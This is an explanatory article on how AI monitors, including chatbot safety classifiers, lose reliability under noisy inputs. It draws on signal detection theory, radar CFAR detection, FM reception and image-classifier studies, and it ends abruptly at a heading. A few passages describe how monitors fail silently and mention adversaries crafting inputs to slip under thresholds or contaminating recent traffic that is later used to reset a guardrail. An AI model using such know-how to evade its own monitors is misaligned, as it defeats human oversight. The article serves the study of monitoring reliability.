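# Detecting when an AI monitor becomes unreliable under noisy inputs

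## How a monitor's scores, thresholds and error rates respond to noise

An AI monitor gives each input or event a score and flags it when the score is high enough. One monitor detects pedestrians in the images from a car's camera, another fraudulent card payments, another harmful requests to a chatbot. Whoever sets up a monitor chooses its threshold and measures its error rates on a sample of clean or familiar inputs. When the inputs later change because of fog, an ageing microphone or a writing style that the sample lacked, the error rates move away from the measured ones, often with no outward sign. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics dating from the 1950s, describes how they move. Machine learning researchers are still working on the newer question of how an operator could notice that the error rates have changed.

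An email junk filter is a familiar example of a monitor. A trained model scores how closely each message resembles junk, and the filter moves high-scoring messages to a separate folder. A reliability check is a second mechanism that warns when the monitor's outputs are no longer reliable. For the junk filter, it could be a small program that compares this week's scores with those from the week the filter was installed and alerts the mail provider when they differ too much.

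The field uses the term "monitoring" loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to any measurement of an AI system after its release, which includes reliability checks among many other things.

### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a listener on a foggy street at night who hears something like footsteps, half sees an outline, and has to decide whether someone is coming. The theory supposes that the listener combines all the evidence into a single number, which is usually larger when someone is there than when the street is empty. The number varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, because the fog, the sounds and the listener's nerves vary. A monitor's score behaves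 the same way. Harmful cases score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags an input. Scores for harmless cases overlap with scores for cases that deserve a flag, so every threshold produces some errors, which two rates describe. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases deserving a flag that get one, and one minus the TPR is the miss rate. The false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The pair of rates at the chosen threshold is the monitor's operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

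The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and it does not depend on any threshold. A related measure, d-prime (d'), is the distance between the mean scores of harmful and harmless cases, measured in standard deviations.

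The ROC curve's name comes from radar engineering. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), which traces citations through the early papers, found no evidence for the many accounts that date the curve's use to the Second World War. British wartime operators looked at the trace on the screen and decided for themselves. The term first appears in 1953, in the work of W. W. Peterson, T. G. Birdsall and W. C. Fox. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) sets out the general problem, in which an observer receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), colleagues soon applied the theory to human hearing and perception.

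### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose that harmless inputs get scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and harmful inputs get scores with mean 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d' is 3. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. With a threshold t, a harmless mean μ₀, a harmful mean μ₁ and a common standard deviation σ, the quantities are:

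- FPR = 1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ)
- TPR = 1 − Φ((t − μ₁)/σ)
- d' = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ
- AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

The last formula comes from subtracting a random harmless score from a random harmful one. In units of σ, the difference has mean d' and standard deviation √2, because the variances of the two scores add. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore Φ(d'/√2).

A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless cases. It lies 0.674 below the harmful mean, so it catches 75% of harmful cases. The monitor is good by most standards, with an AUROC of 0.983, but it misses the other 25% because the operator requires few false alarms.

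Now the inputs change while the threshold stays at 2.326. Three simple distortions cover much of what happens in practice.

In the first case, the scores of harmful and harmless inputs all rise by 0.5. A new camera with a brighter sensor might do this. The FPR rises to 3.4% and the TPR to 88%. The two score distributions are as far apart as before, so the AUROC stays at 0.983.

In the second, noise adds random scatter to every score, which doubles the variance and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.414 but leaves the means unchanged. More harmless inputs score above the threshold, which raises the FPR to 5%, and more harmful inputs score below it, which lowers the TPR to 68%. The AUROC drops to 0.933.

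In the third case, the signal halves. Harmful inputs score 1.5 on average, as could happen if fog removed half the contrast that distinguishes a pedestrian, while harmless scores don't change. The FPR therefore stays at 1%, but the TPR falls to 20% and the AUROC to 0.856.

The table adds what an operator could recover by moving the threshold until the FPR is 1% again.

| Inputs | FPR at 2.326 | TPR at 2.326 | AUROC | Threshold for 1% FPR | TPR at that threshold |
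|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 2.326 | 75% |
| All scores up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 | 2.826 | 75% |
| Variance doubled | 5% | 68% | 0.933 | 3.290 | 42% |
| Signal halved | 1% | 20% | 0.856 | 2.326 | 20% |

Moving the threshold fully corrects for the uniform rise because, as Landy explains, shifting all the scores and the threshold by the same amount leaves every rate unchanged. With added noise, raising the threshold, as radar receivers do when background noise rises, brings the FPR back to 1% but lowers the TPR to 42%. Keeping the TPR at 75% instead means accepting an FPR of 7.4%. When the signal is halved, the threshold still gives an FPR of 1%, but restoring the TPR to 75% requires lowering the threshold to about 0.83, where the monitor flags one in five harmless cases.

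Fixing the FPR at 1% is one way to choose a threshold. Signal detection theory offers another, which takes into account how common harmful cases are and how serious each kind of error is. In Landy's account, the best rule is to flag an input when its score is at least β times as likely among harmful cases as among harmless ones. β rises when harmful cases are rare and falls when misses are serious. These two effects often conflict. At airport security, for example, weapons are very rare but a miss is a disaster. For the clean monitor above, 2.326 is the best threshold if β is about 12. With β held at 12, the best threshold moves to 2.83 after the uniform rise and to 3.15 after the added noise. After the signal halves, it moves only to 2.40, so the original threshold is still almost right, but at 2.40 the monitor catches only 18% of harmful cases, too few to be much use.

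The example also shows why the AUROC is a poor guide to damage at a strict threshold. When d' falls from 3 to 2, the AUROC drops only from 0.983 to 0.921, but the TPR at a threshold of 2.326 drops from 75% to 37%. Many harmful scores were close to the threshold, so even a gradual loss of signal moved a large share of them below it.

### Real scores and calibration sets

Real scores rarely form two bell curves of equal width. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the scores that four safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, gave in normal conditions. Two conventional classifiers, one built on the language model DeBERTa and the other called Text-Moderation, gave scores clustered near zero, with standard deviations of 0.087 and 0.066. Two classifiers built on generative language models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma,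 had standard deviations of 0.144 and 0.141, and heavier tails. The FPR at a strict threshold depends only on the tail. Scores for harmful and harmless inputs can also differ in spread. Landy points out that if the harmful scores are more spread out, the two curves cross twice, and the ideal rule would flag very low scores as well as very high ones, which no single threshold can do.

Developers therefore usually choose the threshold from data, using a set of examples called a calibration set. Suppose the set holds 999 harmless cases and the developer puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If a new harmless case is exchangeable with these, meaning that calibration cases and later cases could swap places without changing the statistics, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. This argument doesn't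 assume that scores follow a bell curve, and most guarantees about thresholds rest on some version of it.

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs on which the developer set up a monitor and the inputs it now receives. Examples include added noise, a new group of customers or a replaced camera. A shift that changes the scores of harmless cases breaks exchangeability, so the 1% guarantee on false alarms no longer holds. The uniform rise and the doubled variance in the example both do this. The halved signal leaves the harmless scores unchanged, so new harmless cases are still exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and the monitor now misses 80% of harmful cases.

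### Random noise and deliberate manipulation

Random noise and deliberate manipulation can look much the same in the altered text, but they call for different measurements. Typing errors in a hurried email are random noise, while a spammer may misspell a drug's name on purpose to get past a filter. Random noise occurs without regard to the threshold, so developers can estimate its average effect in advance by adding similar noise to test data. An attacker tries one variant after another until a harmful input scores below the threshold, so developers need to measure the worst case, which changes whenever the attacker learns something or the developers change the filter.

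Rao and colleagues treat whether a system continues to work as intended as a matter of functionality, and list detecting drift among the open difficulties there. They place attacks and misuse under security, but acknowledge that such categories overlap. The concern here is random noise and other unintended shifts.

### Why labels are missing

An operator who knew the correct answers, or labels, for recent inputs could diagnose all three distortions from the TPR and FPR. Under the equal-width bell curves, d' equals z(TPR) − z(FPR), where z converts a share into its position on the standard bell curve. After the uniform rise, a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 3.4% still give a d' of 3, so moving the threshold fixes the problem. After the added noise, d' falls to 2.1, and after the signal halves, it falls to 1.5. In both cases the monitor has lost information that moving the threshold cannot recover.

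Operators usually don't have labels showing which requests are harmful. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 chatbot requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. On clean inputs it flags about 1,070 requests, including 75 harmful ones. After the uniform rise in scores it flags about 3,500. The operator can see that the count has tripled, but more than 3,000 additional harmful requests would have produced the same count. After the signal halves, the monitor flags about 1,020 requests, a drop that could occur by chance on an ordinary day. Even a team that reads every flagged request would find 20 harmful ones instead of 75, and might reasonably conclude that fewer harmful requests were coming in.

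The harmful requests that the monitor misses are among the 99,000 that nobody reads. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain on average 0.25 harmful requests before the signal halved and 0.8 after, too few to detect the change. A loss of reliability like this, with no error message and no visible drop in confidence, is called a silent failure.

Correct labels can also arrive late or be expensive to obtain. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give examples from business. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a later chargeback, and a loan default becomes visible months after the decision to lend. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that in medicine, labels are expensive or need a person's work, and may not exist yet when a model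 predicts the future. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, report that human reviewers struggle to keep pace as a system gains users.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured detection delay in a simulated decline of a classifier for mental-health data. Its detector raised an alarm once precision, the share of flags that are correct, had fallen more than 5% from its starting level. When labels were available instantly, the alarm came shortly after the decline began, but when they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the simulation ended without an alarm.

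### Checks that work without labels

A label-free method does not need the correct answers for the inputs a monitor receives in use. The simplest kind, which compares current inputs with earlier ones, did badly in the same simulation. The monitoring program tested 22 input features at every step, and with so many tests, some feature crossed the alert threshold by chance even before the drift began. The alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift, and the three features that mattered most to the classifier's predictions showed no detectable change.

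A check that measures changes in a monitor's inputs may not measure what the operator wants to know, which is whether the monitor still performs well. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss rises too far above its level under nominal conditions, those in which the model is known to perform satisfactorily. A good reliability check should warn soon after such a rise and rarely otherwise. Many shifts are harmless by this definition, so a check that reacts to every change in the inputs will waste the operator's attention. Leest and colleagues report that engineers still rely on measures of input drift because they have nothing better, although these measures correlate only weakly with lost performance.

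Estimating current error rates from old labelled data is more ambitious, and a further difficulty is that the same change in the inputs can have different causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database fault may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever and whose risk of leaving has not changed.

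Simulations of both situations tested two methods of estimating the model's F1-score, which combines precision with the TPR. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the current ones, which makes sense if the customers have changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and carries the old labels across, which makes sense if only the recording has changed. The baseline assumed no change in performance.

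When customers really listened less, the average error was 0.01 for importance weighting, 0.12 for the baseline and 0.41 for optimal transport. When the database fault was the cause, the order reversed, with errors of 0.05 for optimal transport, 0.09 for the baseline and 0.16 for importance weighting. When both changes happened at once, importance weighting and optimal transport did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

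## Radar receivers and thresholds that follow the noise

Radar is the oldest case in which engineers worked out in detail what changing noise does to a detector. For years people judged each echo on the display by eye, as the British wartime operators did. Wilson (1983), in *Parametric Study of a Nonsuppressing CFAR Detector*, recounts how integrated circuits then made automatic detection practical. An automatic receiver sorts the returning energy into resolution cells, each covering a small span of distance and sometimes of speed. It measures the power in each cell, which serves as the score, and flags a target where the power exceeds a threshold. A false alarm can occur in any empty cell.

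Radar cells with no target still contain power, because the receiver's electronics generate noise, and rain, sea and ground send back unwanted echoes, called clutter. In the simplest model, this background power follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. If its average is μ, the chance that an empty cell exceeds a threshold T is exp(−T/μ), which is the FPR.

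An FPR of one in 1,000 requires T = μ ln 1,000, or 6.91μ. If the noise power doubles and T stays the same, the exponent halves and the FPR becomes the square root of 0.001, or 3.2%. A receiver that tests 100,000 empty cells per sweep would then produce about 3,160 false alarms per sweep instead of 100. The increase is larger at lower FPRs, because the square root of a smaller number is a larger multiple of that number. *Adaptive Detection Mode with Threshold Control as a Function of Spatially Sampled Clutter-Level Estimates* (Finn and Johnson, 1968) starts from an FPR of one in 100 million, where doubling the noise produces 10,000 times as many false alarms, typically far more than a radar could process.

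### Estimating the noise from neighbouring cells

Their remedy was a form of constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection. Earlier CFAR receivers sampled the noise while the radar was idle between pulses, so they could follow changes in their own electronics but not a rainstorm. Finn and Johnson sampled the cells around the one under test, which the same rain probably covers. The usual version, cell averaging, works as follows:

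1. Take N reference cells in total, half on each side of the cell under test. Skip the cells immediately next to it, the guard cells, because a target's energy can spill into them.
2. Average the power in the reference cells to get a noise estimate Z.
3. Multiply Z by a constant α to get the threshold.
4. Flag the cell under test if its power exceeds αZ, then move along one cell and repeat.

The constant comes from a short calculation. For a given estimate, the FPR is exp(−αZ/μ). Z varies from place to place, and averaging over its possible values gives (1 + α/N)^(−N). The noise level μ has dropped out, so the FPR is the same in any uniform noise of this kind. Setting the expression equal to the target rate P gives

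α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

With N = 16 and P = 0.001, α is 8.64, compared with 6.91 if the receiver knew the noise exactly. It has to be higher because a noise estimate that is too low adds many more false alarms than one that is too high by the same amount prevents. A receiver that used 6.91 with 16 cells would have an FPR of 0.32%, three times the target. The higher threshold reduces sensitivity, so a fluctuating target needs about 25% more power, roughly 1 decibel, to have a 50% chance of detection.

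Using more reference cells reduces the loss. Finn and Johnson put it at under 1 decibel for 30 cells in typical conditions, and at 100 cells they could hardly distinguish the receiver from an ideal one. The method is still in everyday use. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) applies the same formula with 56 reference cells, which would make α 7.35 at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) uses cell averaging to find people indoors, with a square ring of reference cells around the cell under test.

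### Constant false alarms, rising misses

*An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) gives the matching formula for the TPR. If a target's fluctuating echo power is also exponentially distributed, with an average S times the noise power, the TPR is [1 + α/(N(1 + S))]^(−N). The table applies this formula to a target 100 times as strong as the original noise, with N = 16 and an intended FPR of 0.1%. The fixed threshold is ideal for the original noise.

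| Noise power | FPR, fixed threshold | TPR, fixed threshold | FPR, CFAR | TPR, CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 93.4% | 0.1% | 91.8% |
| 2 times | 3.2% | 93.5% | 0.1% | 84.5% |
| 10 times | 50% | 93.9% | 0.1% | 46.5% |
| 100 times | 93% | 96.6% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

At ten times the noise, the fixed threshold still catches the target but also flags half of the empty cells, so its failure is easy to notice. Failure is harder to notice with CFAR, because an operator who counts false alarms sees about 100 in every sweep whether the receiver catches 92% of such targets or 2%. CFAR keeps the false alarm rate constant, but it doesn't preserve the receiver's ability to tell targets from noise. Keeping the original TPR at ten times the noise would mean accepting false alarms in 40% of empty cells.

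A CFAR receiver does, however, compute the one number that could reveal the loss, the noise estimate Z. Z needs no labels, and an engineer can convert it into lost range. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so when the noise doubles, a given target must come about 16% closer to stand out as well as before. At ten times the noise, it must come 44% closer. The conversion assumes a target of known strength, which the engineer has to choose.

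### Why radar engineers fix the false-alarm rate

The rule in Landy's account of signal detection theory requires knowing how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is, but a radar designer rarely knows how many aircraft will appear in a given cell of sky. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) laid the foundation for an approach that doesn't need that number. The designer caps the FPR, then chooses the rule with the highest TPR within that cap. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, the best such rule compares the likelihood of the observation under the two hypotheses.

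In the radar model, the likelihood ratio for a cell with power x is exp[(x/μ) · S/(1 + S)]/(1 + S). It rises with x for every target strength S, so the best rule is a threshold on power. A false-alarm cap of P sets that threshold at μ ln(1/P), so the designer needs to know μ but nothing about the target.

A practical reason to control false alarms instead of misses is that the receiver can sample the background continuously but cannot sample targets that have not arrived. The optimal rule still assumes that μ is known exactly, and Weinberg points out that substituting an estimate can make the FPR vary unacceptably. Engineers therefore accept a small, predictable loss of sensitivity in return for a stable FPR. Cell averaging is the best sliding-window CFAR method for a fluctuating target in uniform exponential noise.

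The cap on false alarms doesn't account for how much harm a miss would do, though. A lookout for incoming missiles might reasonably accept more false alarms as the noise rises, but a CFAR receiver with a constant α doesn't allow for that.

### When the reference cells are contaminated

The formula for α assumes that the reference cells contain the same kind of noise as the cell under test and nothing else, which is not true at the edge of a rainstorm. Suppose the rain starts exactly at the cell under test, so that 8 of the 16 reference cells lie in clear air. If the rain doubles the noise, the FPR rises from 0.1% to 0.47%, and if it raises the noise tenfold, to 2.1%. Just outside the tenfold rain, noisy reference cells raise the threshold for a quiet cell under test, and the TPR for the target in the table falls from 92% to 63%.

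This is still better than a fixed threshold. In Finn and Johnson's worst case, where about half the reference cells were in clear air, doubling the noise multiplied false alarms by less than 40 instead of 10,000. *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983) describes a similar problem with patches of clutter smaller than the reference window. The receiver always averages in some clear air, so it underestimates the clutter even at the centre of the patch and reports false targets there.

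A second target among the reference cells reduces detection more, because the receiver counts its echo as noise. In the example, the TPR falls from 92% to 60% if one of the 16 cells holds a target as strong as the one under test, and to 15% if the second target is ten times as strong. Wilson simulated a steady target with 24 reference cells and found that interference three times the target's strength cut the probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.1.

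One common variant, designed for noise edges, averages the two halves of the window separately and uses the larger average. Rohling found that with 16 reference cells this variant could detect neither of two equally strong targets, however strong they were. For an FPR of one in a million, the multiplier α is 19.36. A target of power A in the other target's window adds A/8 to the average of its half, which raises the threshold for the other target to at least 2.4A, above that target's own power of A.

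Rohling's alternative sorts the reference cells by power and uses one value from the sorted list, such as the 24th smallest of 32, as the noise estimate. Several strong interfering signals then have little effect on the estimate. In uniform noise, the loss is about 0.5 decibels with 32 cells. Wilson divided 24 cells into six batches of four and required the cell under test to exceed at least four of the six thresholds, one from each batch. One contaminated batch lowered the TPR only from about 0.85 to 0.8, no matter how strong the interference. With three contaminated batches, strong interference left fewer than four thresholds that the cell could exceed.

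Edges are harder to fix. Rohling's plots of individual simulated sweeps show the sorted-list threshold closely following the edge of a clutter area. Weinberg estimated the FPR itself as clutter filled the window, and found that the sorted list and the plain average controlled it in much the same way. With both methods, the FPR fell below the target as clutter entered the window, jumped above it when the clutter reached the cell under test, and returned to it once clutter filled the window. The sorted list is therefore better established as a fix for second targets than for edges.

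*VI-CFAR*, one of the methods that *The Finer Points* (2024) compares for estimating a vehicle's motion from radar, checks its noise reference before using it by testing how evenly the power is spread in each half of the window. If both halves are even and have similar averages, it uses them all. If both are even but their averages differ, it assumes an edge and uses the larger average. If neither is even, it uses the smaller average, since targets have probably contaminated both halves. This check needs no labels. Resetting a guardrail's threshold from recent traffic carries the same risk of contamination, because that traffic may already contain attacks.

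Even when the noise is uniform across the window, the threshold can also be wrong if the noise distribution has a different shape from the one assumed. Finn and Johnson considered a threshold set for one false alarm in 100 million in ground clutter whose steady component carried twice the energy of its random part. If the steady component disappeared, the FPR rose to 3.3 in 100,000, about 3,300 times the design value. The receiver was still tracking the average power, but the tail of the distribution had changed relative to the average. Weinberg reports the same problem at sea, where the distribution of wave echoes developed longer tails than the exponential model allows as radar resolution improved. Older CFAR designs then either failed to hold the FPR or lost too much sensitivity.

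### The sudden collapse in FM reception

Under CFAR, the average TPR falls smoothly as the noise rises. Other receivers perform well at first and then fail abruptly. The classic example is frequency modulation (FM), which carries a message as small changes in the frequency of a radio wave. Klapper (1970), in *Selected Papers on Frequency Modulation*, credits Edwin Armstrong with showing in 1936 that spreading the signal over a wider band of frequencies made it more resistant to noise. That resistance ends at the FM threshold, which is a level of input quality, not a score. Below it, the signal-to-noise ratio at the output falls much faster than the ratio at the input.

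The cause is a nonlinear step in the receiver. The carrier is like a rotating arrow, and the noise is like a usually smaller arrow of random length and direction attached to its tip. The receiver measures how fast the combined arrow turns. While the noise arrow is shorter than the carrier, it only makes the combined arrow wobble, and halving the ratio of carrier power to noise power roughly halves the quality of the output. But occasionally the noise exceeds the carrier and points against it. The combined arrow can then swing all the way round, adding a full turn that was not in the message. The receiver turns this into a sharp pulse, which the listener hears as a click.

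At any instant, the chance that the part of the noise opposing the carrier exceeds it is 1 − Φ(√(2ρ)), where ρ is the carrier-to-noise power ratio. This chance rises about 200-fold, from about 4 in a million to about 8 in 10,000, when ρ falls from 10 to 5. As with the fixed radar threshold, errors come from rare noise peaks that exceed a fixed level, here the strength of the carrier, so a modest increase in the noise multiplies them.

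Klapper credits S. O. Rice's 1963 paper with the analysis in terms of clicks. *Theory of Error Rates for Digital FM* (1966), from Bell Labs, also names J. Cohn, who used the idea earlier. In *An Analysis and Synthesis Procedure for Feedback FM Systems* (1963), Wojnar found that the impulsive noise from these clicks predominates near the threshold in most conventional FM systems.

The threshold also limits the advantage that Armstrong discovered. The teaching site All About Circuits gives an example in which the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 15 decibels, or 32 to 1, if the same power carried the message without modulation. At this power, increasing the frequency swing from 2 to 5 times the highest frequency in the message makes the output worse instead of better. By the usual rule for FM bandwidth, the wider signal needs a receiver with twice the bandwidth, which admits twice the noise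 and cuts ρ from about 5.3 to 2.6.

Simple AM receivers also have a threshold. They recover the message from the radio wave's amplitude, and when the noise is much stronger than the carrier, the output contains the message multiplied by a randomly varying factor. Engineers found that they could lower the threshold in FM. Klapper describes FM receivers that feed their output back to track the carrier, which lets them work at considerably lower carrier-to-noise ratios.

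## Whether image classifiers fail gradually or all at once

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry", and outputs the class with the highest score. If its accuracy falls gradually as noise increases, the operator can use tests at moderate noise to roughly predict its accuracy under heavier noise, but if accuracy collapses at a critical noise level, as FM reception does, tests below that level give little warning.

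Thomas Seidler and Markus Abel found what they regard as a collapse, which they call the cognition transition. They compare it with phase transitions in physics, such as the change from gas to liquid.

### The cognition transition

In an early experiment, Seidler and Abel (*Transition of Model Performance in Dependence of the Amount of Data Corruption*, 2024) trained small neural networks on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. Each network had one hidden layer of 2 to 128 units. They added noise to the images and trained ten networks for each combination of size and noise level, about 800 in all. With little noise, the smallest network classified about 20% of the test images correctly and the largest about 75%. Accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve as the noise grew. When they rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1, those for all network sizes nearly coincided.

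In 2025 the pair tested much larger networks, eight pretrained versions of the EfficientNet image classifier. The smallest, B0, has 5.3 million parameters and the largest, B7, has 66 million. All eight were trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and the pair added noise only to the test images. The noise process comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures by learning to remove noise. Each step t scales down the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) with variance β = 0.0001 + 0.000004t. The process runs for 5,000 steps, continuing long after the picture is no longer visible.

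Accuracy fell sharply towards zero between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Larger networks were generally more accurate and their accuracy fell more steeply, but the pair reported a single critical step, 1,845.934, for all eight networks.

EfficientNet B0 and B7 differ in size by a factor of only about 12, too little to establish a scaling law. The two researchers therefore trained smaller EfficientNets from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These networks spanned three powers of ten in size, starting from about 10,000 parameters. The researchers measured the width of the transition as the difference in β between two accuracy levels, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The width narrowed as networks grew, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.27. A network ten times larger would therefore fail over a range of β about 1.9 times narrower, and an infinitely large one would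 fail at a single noise level. The researchers expect such transitions throughout deep learning, although they tested only one family of networks and one kind of noise.

### How much of the cliff comes from the step count

The pair plotted accuracy against the number of steps, but the amount of noise varies by step. β grows with t, and every step also shrinks what remains of the picture. In the standard form of this process, the share of the image's variance that survives t steps is roughly exp(−(0.0001t + 0.000002t²)). The figures in the table are recalculated from the published schedule and are not the pair's own.

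| Step | Image variance left | Noise amplitude relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.7 |
| 1,500 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,846 | 0.1% | 33 |
| 2,000 | 0.03% | 60 |

Accuracy collapsed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Over that range the step count doubles, but the noise grows more than twentyfold relative to the signal, so the drop looks abrupt partly because accuracy is plotted against step count. In their 2024 experiment, Seidler and Abel plotted it against the logarithm of the noise-to-signal ratio instead, and the fall looked smooth.

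Plotting against steps also affects the comparison between network sizes. A 3.3-fold increase in relative noise takes about 530 steps if it starts at step 500, but only about 350 if it starts at step 1,500. A large network that starts to fail at a later step will therefore seem to fail more abruptly, even if its failure spans the same relative increase in noise. This effect is a factor of about 1.5, whereas an exponent of 0.27 implies a factor of 6.5 over three powers of ten in size, so most of the narrowing needs another explanation. In contrast, the width of the 2024 curves did not depend on size, which may be because the networks in that experiment were tiny and had trained on noisy images.

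In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) scored noisy pictures by how much a classifier favoured one class over another, and looked for the critical noise level at which the scores split into two groups. This level depended on the scale used for the scores. Compressing the same scores with a standard mathematical function moved it by a median factor of 4.5, but the order in which pairs of classes separated changed much less.

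### Whether the images run out of information

Eight networks share a critical step, which suggests a limit in the images themselves. The pair argue that the images contain no information at that point. But when only 0.1% of the variance survives, every network is close to guessing, so their accuracy curves will appear to meet there.

The claim that no information remains is also too strong, because a known photograph could still be detected in the noise at step 1,846. An EfficientNet test image had 384 × 384 pixels in three colours, or 442,368 numbers. Someone who had the original photograph could multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the noisy version and add up the products. With pixel values scaled to a variance of 1, as in the 2024 experiment, the total would be about 20 standard deviations above the average for pure noise. Recognising a dog that nobody has seen before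 is much harder than confirming a known photograph.

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) gives better evidence that the data can set a threshold. The researchers added noise to ImageNet pictures for up to 1,000 steps, had a diffusion model remove it, and compared the results with the originals. After a little noise, only details changed. At around 500 steps, the class changed suddenly, so a leopard could come back as a wolf with similar eyes and ears. They also ran 10,000 originals and their regenerated versions through another classifier. As the noise increased, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply, while features in the classifier's early layers changed smoothly.

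Their explanation treats an image as a tree, with the class at the root, parts such as heads and paws on the branches, and edges at the tips. The chance of recovering the root drops suddenly at a threshold when the tree is very deep, but the chance of recovering the lower levels declines smoothly. The experiment tests what a generator rebuilds from a noisy picture, which is a different task from classifying the picture. Its axis also counts steps.

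Khilar's classifier, trained on noisy images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, lost accuracy gradually as noise increased. Its accuracy was 85% on nearly clean images, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and fell to 76% at 0.5, 64% at 1, 49% at 2 and 34% at 4, where guessing would give 10%. The diffusion model in the same study determined whether an image would show a vehicle or an animal at about twice the noise level at which it determined which animal. As noise rises, a system can therefore lose fine distinctions well before coarse ones.

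### Why many rivals make a steep fall

Some of the steepness comes from the number of classes. Suppose the right class outscores each of the K − 1 other classes by m on average, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation s. If the noise in the right class's score is z standard deviations, the chance that one other class scores lower is Φ(z + m/s), and the chance that they all do is Φ(z + m/s)^(K−1). Averaging over z gives the accuracy. The table compares the result with a two-way monitor whose threshold holds the FPR at 1%, with d' in place of m/s.

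| m/s, or d' | Accuracy, 2 classes | Accuracy, 10 classes | Accuracy, 1,000 classes | Monitor's TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 98% | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 41% | 75% |
| 2 | 92% | 67% | 12% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 51% | 5% | 20% |

With 1,000 classes, the loss of signal cuts the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 5%, but with two classes the same loss only cuts it to 86%. With 1,000 classes, the correct class must outscore the highest-scoring of 999 wrong classes, whose score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the wrong classes' mean. A strict threshold also requires a high score, so the monitor's TPR falls steeply too. Two-class accuracy follows the same formula as the AUROC, and both reflect little of that loss.

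This arithmetic fits the EfficientNet result quite well. If noise in the scores grows in proportion to relative noise in the image, the drop from 5 to 1.5 takes a 3.3-fold increase in noise. Starting from step 1,000, that happens by about step 1,460, so a thousand-way classifier would go from 95% to 5% within a tenth of the 5,000-step axis. The calculation involves no phase transition, but it doesn't explain why larger networks fell more steeply.

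*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) gives a more general version. For a given image, let u be the chance that the right class outscores one rival picked at random. With k classes, the chance that it outscores all the others is u^(k−1), and the expected accuracy is the average of this over images. An image with u = 0.999 has a 99.9% chance of being classified correctly against one rival but only a 37% chance against 999.

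The result assumes that the classes are drawn at random from a larger population and that the classifier learns each class's score separately. Zheng and colleagues point out that multilayer neural networks do not meet the second assumption. Some classes are also easier to confuse than others, since a classifier that gets a dog's breed wrong will usually pick another breed. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how accuracy falls but cannot predict a particular network's accuracy.

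*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) reports the accuracy of a binary classifier that judged whether noisy CIFAR-10 images met a condition on their red pixels. Accuracy fell gradually, from 96.7% on clean images to 88.5% at diffusion step 250, 77.5% at step 500 and 72.6% at step 750. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 73.2%, so the classifier was useless by step 750. When one answer is much more common than the other, as in most monitoring, accuracy can remain high even when a classifier has failed completely.

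### Robustness curves

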